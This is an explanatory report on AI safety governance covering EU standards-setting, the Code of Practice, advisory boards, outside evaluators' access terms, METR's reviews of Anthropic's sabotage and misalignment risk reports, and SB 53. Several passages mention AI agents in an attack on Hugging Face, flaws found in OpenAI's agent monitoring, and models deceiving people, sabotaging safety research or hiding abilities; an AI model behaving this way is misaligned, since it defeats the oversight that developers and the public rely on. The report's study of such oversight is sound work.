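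The Commission is a non-voting observer in JTC 21, but it decides whether a finished standard gets legal effect, so the experts have to satisfy it as well as one another. About a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together.

### The October 2025 shortcut

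On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, postponed new projects unrelated to the AI Act. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two more controversial measures the boards took in mid-October. The first allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the usual final vote and publish a draft once it had passed its enquiry vote. The second asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments".

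Leaders of several of the standards projects objected in writing that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that the critics warned the streamlined process was likely to do serious harm.

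CEN and CENELEC (2025) quickly replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the drafting groups would consist of already active experts, and that everyone could still comment during the public enquiry. They said they had consulted institutional partners and the European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups.

The critics had the stronger argument about drafting. Whoever writes the text that everyone else comments on has an advantage, because an expert who wants a different approach has to persuade the group to undo finished work. The phrase "final comments" also suggests that she gets only one chance to do so.

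ISO and IEC also skip the last vote when a draft passes its enquiry and needs no technical changes. If it does need them, the revised text normally goes to another vote. CEN and CENELEC said that if they skipped the vote, they would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If an objector found a serious flaw during the enquiry but was outvoted, the standard could therefore be published and in use before anyone had to address the flaw.

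In response to the dispute, JTC 21's chair worked with the project leaders and the heads of the working groups on a plan for carrying out the decision that took the experts' concerns into account, although the newsletter does not say which concerns the plan met. The Commission backed the boards. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that, at the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This explanation differs from blaming too much consensus, and it gives some support to using small groups of experienced drafters.

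### A unanimous draft that failed its vote

The first requested standard to reach public enquiry covered quality management. The working group agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting. The draft failed the enquiry, which closed in January and drew 1,288 comments. According to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter, it missed both thresholds that CEN and CENELEC apply, one for the number of national members in favour and one for the share of population they represent.

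Experts who had worked together for years had fully agreed on a text that too few countries would accept. The newsletter does not give the countries' reasons for voting against it, but some may have found it too demanding and others too weak. The shortcut required a successful enquiry, so it did not apply. The editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group set aside five days in London in March to discuss the answers people wanted reconsidered.

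The vote weakens the case for bypassing the working groups, although this draft had gone through one in the usual way. If a text with unanimous expert support can fail, a text that a small group drafted and experts had little chance to dispute seems at least as likely to fail. The vote also supports CEN and CENELEC's claim that the enquiry remained a real check.

The other drafts were further behind in February 2026.

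| Subject of the draft | Position |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Finished in December and with the Commission for review before the enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission for review |
| Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | Still under revision, due to reach the Commission by 15 June |

CEN and CENELEC adopted the shortcut to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the EU later moved the deadline. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said a delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were in place before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* reported that, under a deal in May 2026, the rules will apply to stand-alone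 systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into other products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the EU has amended the act and that it will take full effect in 2028.

The extra time removes much of the reason for an emergency procedure, but the pressure for speed remains. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use "common specifications" in place of standards that are not ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). With a credible fallback, a member who blocks a text in JTC 21 can no longer assume that no text will result.

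### Who can afford to object

Members can use their right to comment only if they have the time. In January 2026, JTC 21 experts who disliked the editor's answers on the accuracy and robustness draft had until the 27th to ask for reconsideration, and the group reviewed the requests on the 28th and 30th. For the risk management draft, it worked through more than 400 requests. An engineer paid to follow one standard can keep up with this, but a campaigner who follows six alongside other work probably can't, and strict time limits widen the gap.

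The available counts of who takes part in JTC 21 seem to conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, looked at 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. In response, the Commission cited the committee's own survey from spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

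The figures are closer than they look, because the Observatory counted 45% of members as not representing companies or consultancies, and the survey's "independents" may include consultants whom the Observatory grouped with companies. The survey drew replies from 146 of 195 eligible participants, a good response, though ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. The Commission's grouping doesn't show how many of the experts came from civil society alone, which is the figure that matters most here.

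Public money narrows the gap a little. On average the Commission gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover work on every kind of product, not only AI. The funding has given the groups some influence, since Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the AI work. But these groups cannot vote in place of the national members. An organisation such as SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, can attend as part of a national delegation, but it has to persuade the rest of that delegation first.

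Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must not reveal other participants' identities or employers unless those people consent or the official minutes include the information. Even the Commission said it had no record of the experts' employers. The Observatory asked for affiliations, minutes and working documents to be made public. The Commission refused to treat drafts as part of EU law and said disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

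Secrecy gives an individual expert some protection, because she can argue against her employer's interest without the press reporting it. It also protects a company's lobbyist. Publishing each expert's affiliation, but not what each person said, would keep most of the protection for the individual expert and remove much of the lobbyist's. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, decided the Observatory's complaint on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

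### Whether consensus weakens the text

A consensus rule might weaken a safety standard, because the more agreement a body requires, the closer its text moves to what the most reluctant members want. In a simple example, twelve countries are deciding how many safety tests a developer must run each year. The first will accept no more than one, the second no more than two, and so on up to twelve. If all twelve must approve, they can require only one test. If three-quarters must approve, they can require four, because nine countries will accept that many. A simple majority would allow six.

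The example assumes that every objector wants a weaker standard. In practice some countries would reject a standard with only one test as useless, so a weak text can fail too. Drafters may then choose wording that both sides can accept because each reads it differently, such as requiring "appropriate testing" without giving a number. This keeps members together by leaving their disagreement to the companies and auditors who have to apply the text.

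JTC 21 shows some signs of this pressure. It set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. That made the standard thinner, at least for a time, although the stated reason was speed, not compromise between opponents. At ISO and IEC, a committee that cannot settle its technical disputes in time can publish the text as a Technical Specification until it can agree on a full standard. The content may survive intact, but it has a lower status.

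The Commission, by contrast, pushes for precise wording. It uses a checklist to assess whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. It sent back the cybersecurity draft with a list of improvements, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. A vague compromise that satisfied every country could still fail this review. Part of JTC 21's delay may therefore come from a refusal to settle for weaker wording, but outsiders can't confirm this because the successive drafts they would need to compare are confidential.

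Members also have reasons to stay besides weak wording. A country that left JTC 21 would lose its influence, and its companies would still have to deal with the standard. The project leaders who objected in October 2025 had a similar reason to write a letter and go on arguing. No breakaway committee appears to have followed. An AI researcher can join a rival company or start a new one, but nobody can set up a second body whose standards the EU must recognise, so most dissenters in standards work stay and argue.

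## Expert panels and outside evaluators

Unlike countries on a standards committee, experts whom a government or company appoints to advise on AI safety usually have no vote, or one that the appointing body can ignore. If they lose an argument, they can publish their view or resign. Outside evaluators, who check a company's safety work, need the company's permission to see the evidence and to publish much of it.

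### How experts wrote Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025, before any harmonised standard existed. To fill the gap, the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the act.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with identifying risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere took part, but they did not vote. The chairs published each draft, then collected written comments and held meetings before writing the next. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March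 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, because the companies would have to apply the code and it would achieve little if they refused to sign. Campaigners objected that the workshops gave the most influence to the companies the code was meant to restrain. The chairs explained their main changes with each draft but, unlike an ISO committee, did not have to answer every comment.

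The sharpest dispute was over which dangers every developer of the most capable models must assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final code left discrimination off the compulsory list, which has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. However, developers must also consider whether their models create other serious risks, including to fundamental rights.

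### Signing, signing in part and refusing

By early August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

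Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. It could do this because the chairs had divided the code into three chapters. If the code had been a single text, xAI would have had to accept rules it opposed or reject safety rules it said it supported. Separate chapters kept a dissenting company in part of the agreement but also let it choose its obligations.

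The companies complained publicly much more about copyright and legal uncertainty than about safety thresholds. One likely reason is that the safety chapter resembles the frameworks many of them already had. It asks developers to define their own acceptable levels of risk, as the Seoul commitments did. Meta and xAI still had to obey the AI Act, so refusing to sign meant they had to show compliance in some other way.

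### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts contribute to each edition. A panel of government nominees comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD as the report's backers.

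The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which avoids the subject governments would probably disagree on most. Where experts disagree about the evidence, it describes the range of opinion. For example, the January 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

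Attributing a dissenting view to "some experts" treats a minority more fairly than a vague sentence that everyone can accept. But the phrase could mean three people or fifty, and readers cannot tell who holds which view or why. An anonymous poll of the contributors on the main disputed questions would show how opinion was divided without exposing anyone to pressure from their government.

A government can also withhold its support. The United States had backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report and commented on drafts of the second, but it declined to back the final text, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. The second edition was still published in February 2026, with the support of about 30 other countries. A unanimity rule might have forced the writers to weaken the text or drop it. The refusal did not show which findings, if any, the US government disputed, so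 it was much less informative than a written dissent.

### Axon's ethics board and Google's council

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board's advice was not binding, but the company sometimes followed it. In 2019, for instance, Axon agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras.

In spring 2022 the board considered a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much broader and also involved constant surveillance. The board had never reviewed it, and members had urged Smith not to announce it. Nine of the 12 members resigned in early June. Axon paused the project as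 news of the resignations emerged.

The vote alone changed nothing, but it made the resignations more damaging because the public could see that Axon had overruled its own experts. The members could use the threat of resigning only once. The board that had opposed face recognition was already gone when the Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list.

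Google announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before the first of four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, immigrants and climate change. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had declined to serve. Google had presumably wanted a range of political views, but the petition's organisers objected to James's appointment, which the company had made without consulting them. The council might have met if Google had agreed with staff beforehand on how to choose its members.

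OpenAI had a similar dispute with its advisers more recently. In October 2025 it appointed eight specialists to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. On the same day, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to the Wall Street Journal, the council unanimously objected when OpenAI told it in January 2026 that the plan was going ahead. OpenAI postponed the feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March. Staff and investors had also raised concerns, so it is unclear how much the council's opposition contributed.

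### Terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can examine a company's models, data and internal systems, while advisory boards usually know only what the company tells them, so companies have more reason to control what evaluators publish. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, METR responded by publicly proposing that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

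Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though the company says it will generally try to share them when a question requires it.

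Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. If SecureBio strongly disagreed with the chapter, Anthropic could keep the disagreement private. Details that might help someone build a weapon may warrant extra caution, but redaction could protect them without giving the company control over the whole review. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions.

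OpenAI set different terms for two projects that overlapped in summer 2026. One was an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes that inquiry in detail. In the other, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times reported the terms of that test in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

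METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an agreement that predated the embedded team. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints a German version of METR's statement on those redactions.

| Project | Access | What the company could redact | What evaluators could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded METR team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, with access like that of employees | Material in narrow, agreed categories | They can publicly call redactions unjustified without revealing the content |
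| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings relied on it significantly |
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, July and August | Three people on site for six days, with agents' messages and transcripts | Any non-public information | The scope and terms, plus descriptions of redactions agreed with OpenAI |
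| Monitoring test at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, with code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |

The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the monitoring test but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They had never meant the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the faults affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this, so the public had to take the company's word about the repairs.

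The right to disclose redactions matters because readers can then judge how far to trust the rest of a report. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty raw extracts from its agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers knew which passages they could not check. They also stated at the top of their report that, apart from the cases they had marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

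In the research-speed study, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind them. METR supplied a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". Even if METR had that independence, readers cannot tell without the redacted evidence whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

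### How METR disagreed with Anthropic's Risk Report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For the first, Anthropic also published an internal review by two of its researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). This put staff criticism on the public record, which Anthropic's current policy does not guarantee. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low, and found the redactions justified on balance.

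METR's later reviews were more critical of Anthropic's reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

Anthropic had a chance to respond to both reviews. After METR examined one version of a report, Anthropic gave it planned revisions. METR took these into account in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still found the support inadequate. It published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. The process does not require Anthropic to satisfy the reviewer.

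In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported. Misaligned models are those that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR published its review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

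METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on the reasons for it, and the reasons affect how long the rating will hold. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, provided that the safeguards improve too, but if the risk is low because of the models' limitations, each more capable model weakens the case for the rating. A company that accepted METR's reasoning would have to reassess the risk before training or using a much stronger model, even if its last report had been reassuring.

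METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the same tests might have produced much the same report even if the risk had been moderate. This makes METR's agreement weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

The review also shows the value of seeing unredacted evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that judgment but not the examples. Anthropic might be able to explain the examples, but outsiders who can't see them would have no good way to decide between its explanation and METR's judgment. A second evaluator with the same access could help, and Anthropic's trustees could request one.

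### Disagreement among the evaluators

Evaluators also disagree with one another. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, in the study of research speed, METR acknowledged some disagreement and uncertainty within its team but said it believed Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's plausible range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. Both a modest speed-up and a dramatic one are therefore consistent with the evidence. The range does not show whether the researchers shared the same uncertainty or held firm but different views.

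METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote publicly that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, which makes her reading look better than METR's more cautious formal review. METR could publish a compromise and still let a dissenting colleague speak for herself, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have no comparable public outlet.

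Confidentiality could make such disagreement rarer. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves few people at METR who can tell the team if it has misread the evidence.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic. The main difference is that AI companies can choose their reviewers and end their access by letting an agreement lapse, which banks cannot do with their examiners. AI companies also negotiate the scope of the review. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, and the scope excluded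 OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

METR depends less on money from the companies it assesses than an ordinary auditor would. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face inquiry. In August 2026 METR disclosed that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive the loss of any one company's help. The access would be harder to replace, because only OpenAI can show METR its transcripts.

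The investigators admitted to feeling this pressure. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell how much the investigators softened the report's emphasis and tone, which affect how alarmed a reader becomes.

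Evaluators have asked for more access even though they depend on the company. After they pointed out that their set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set. METR has also tried to rely less on any single company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise. If several companies accept the same exercise, one that refuses the next round or insists on much heavier redactions will stand out.

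OpenAI's November 2026 agreements spread the work further, among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish its findings, but its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed with Korbak that the agreements fell short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that promise. Evaluators can criticise OpenAI's models under the agreements but still need the company's consent to investigate questions outside their scope.

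## When dissent and revision meet the law

Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, but a state attorney general can subpoena internal documents and ask a court to punish the company. Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, so an employee who reports such a breach may now be reporting a violation of the law.

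### What SB 53 requires of a company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

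Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, theft of model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The legislature left the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, but a company that does not comply with its own framework breaks the law.

The company can still change the framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and SB 53 does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

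SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Executives would probably worry more about the subpoenas and publicity of an investigation than about the fine.

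California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that exclusion a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to strengthen it, although one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

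### Which employees SB 53 protects

The special protections in SB 53 are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft protected employees in general, and another would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed both provisions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

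A covered employee may report what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may report such a danger even if no rule has been broken. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

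California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report illegal conduct. Suppose a biosecurity tester and a website engineer both learn that a model is dangerous in a way the framework doesn't cover. SB 53 protects the tester if she tells the attorney general, but the engineer has much weaker protection because he has no violation to report.

Each large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A covered employee at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore has a legal route to the board, which the companies' published policies do not clearly provide, though a quarterly report may reach directors long after a launch.

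If the company punishes her, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can temporarily block the punishment and must consider whether leaving it in place would discourage other staff. These rules protect her much more than an employer's promise not to retaliate, though the company could still win if it had good evidence of an unrelated leak.

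### New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act now uses SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. As in California, private citizens cannot sue under the act.

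The main difference from California's SB 53 is that New York will have a dedicated office, inside its Department of Financial Services, with the power to write rules. The office could tell companies how precise a framework must be, which nobody can do under SB 53. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's covered-employee section, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. That law is broader in one respect, because it protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

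Both state laws face federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order does not repeal state laws, but a court or Congress could override them.

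Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, and employers could not make them waive these rights. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

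### What Europe adds

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

A company that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and then breaks it loses an easy way of showing that it complies with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission may examine whether it has broken the act. The company does not automatically owe a fine for breaking the code. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must explain each framework update in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

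A harmonised standard has a stronger effect because a company that follows it is presumed to comply. A company that uses another method has to show that the method meets the act's requirements.

The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, including, in limited cases, those who go public. Once a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But the directive works through national laws, which a researcher in San Francisco who reports to Brussels may have trouble using against an American employer.

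### A promise dropped the week before a launch

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model without a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Its executives delete the promise on 8 June and release a model without the filter on 15 June. The table compares what could follow, depending on which of four places the promise appeared in.

| Where the promise stood | Who could object inside the process | Who could sue or fine | What they would have to show |
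|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy, with no law on frameworks | Staff, through whatever channels the company offers | A public authority or consumers, under general deception law | The company misled people about X |
| Framework under SB 53 | Staff, with special protection for covered employees | California's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The company broke the framework in force, missed a publication duty or misled the public |
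| Framework under the Code of Practice | Staff and the AI Office | The European Commission, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The company failed to meet the act's duty to control serious risks |
| Harmonised standard that requires X | Members of the standards body, when it revises the text | The authority enforcing the relevant part of the act | X is missing and nothing else meets the legal requirement |

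If a safety commitment exists only in a company policy, deleting it is probably legal. A regulator would have to argue that the company deceived people, for instance by continuing to advertise the commitment after executives had decided to drop it. Internal messages showing when they made that decision would be valuable evidence, and an employee may be the only person able to point investigators to them.

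Under SB 53, the company can amend its framework and then comply with the new version, which limits the law's effect. It has until 8 July, 23 days after the launch, to publish the amendment and its reasons. But by launch day it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil the framework. The company would find it hard to write that report honestly without revealing that it had removed X. If the old framework was still on its website, the attorney general could argue that the company was misleading the public, though no court appears to have decided whether the 30 days allowed for publishing an amendment would be a defence.

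The exact dates could decide the case. If executives agreed only informally on 8 June and did not amend the framework until 20 June, the launch broke the framework in force at the time. A covered employee could send the attorney general the release approval and the dated draft of the amendment. But if the company amended the framework in time and described the launch truthfully, her best legal ground would be that releasing the model without X created a specific and substantial danger.

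Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office would have the new text by launch day. Deleting the sentence would not settle the matter, because a signatory must judge a model's risks acceptable before release and be able to justify that judgment. The Commission could demand documents, test the model and restrict its sale. The company would win if it could show that another safeguard worked as well as X.

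The company could not delete a requirement from a harmonised standard, because it does not control the text. It could stop following the standard, but it would lose the presumption of compliance. This arrangement is the strongest of the four, but it is hypothetical for now. The AI standards closest to completion are for high-risk systems, whose rules apply from December 2027, and none yet covers the safety of general-purpose models.

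### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project said the model had crossed the "high" threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

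OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI had said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

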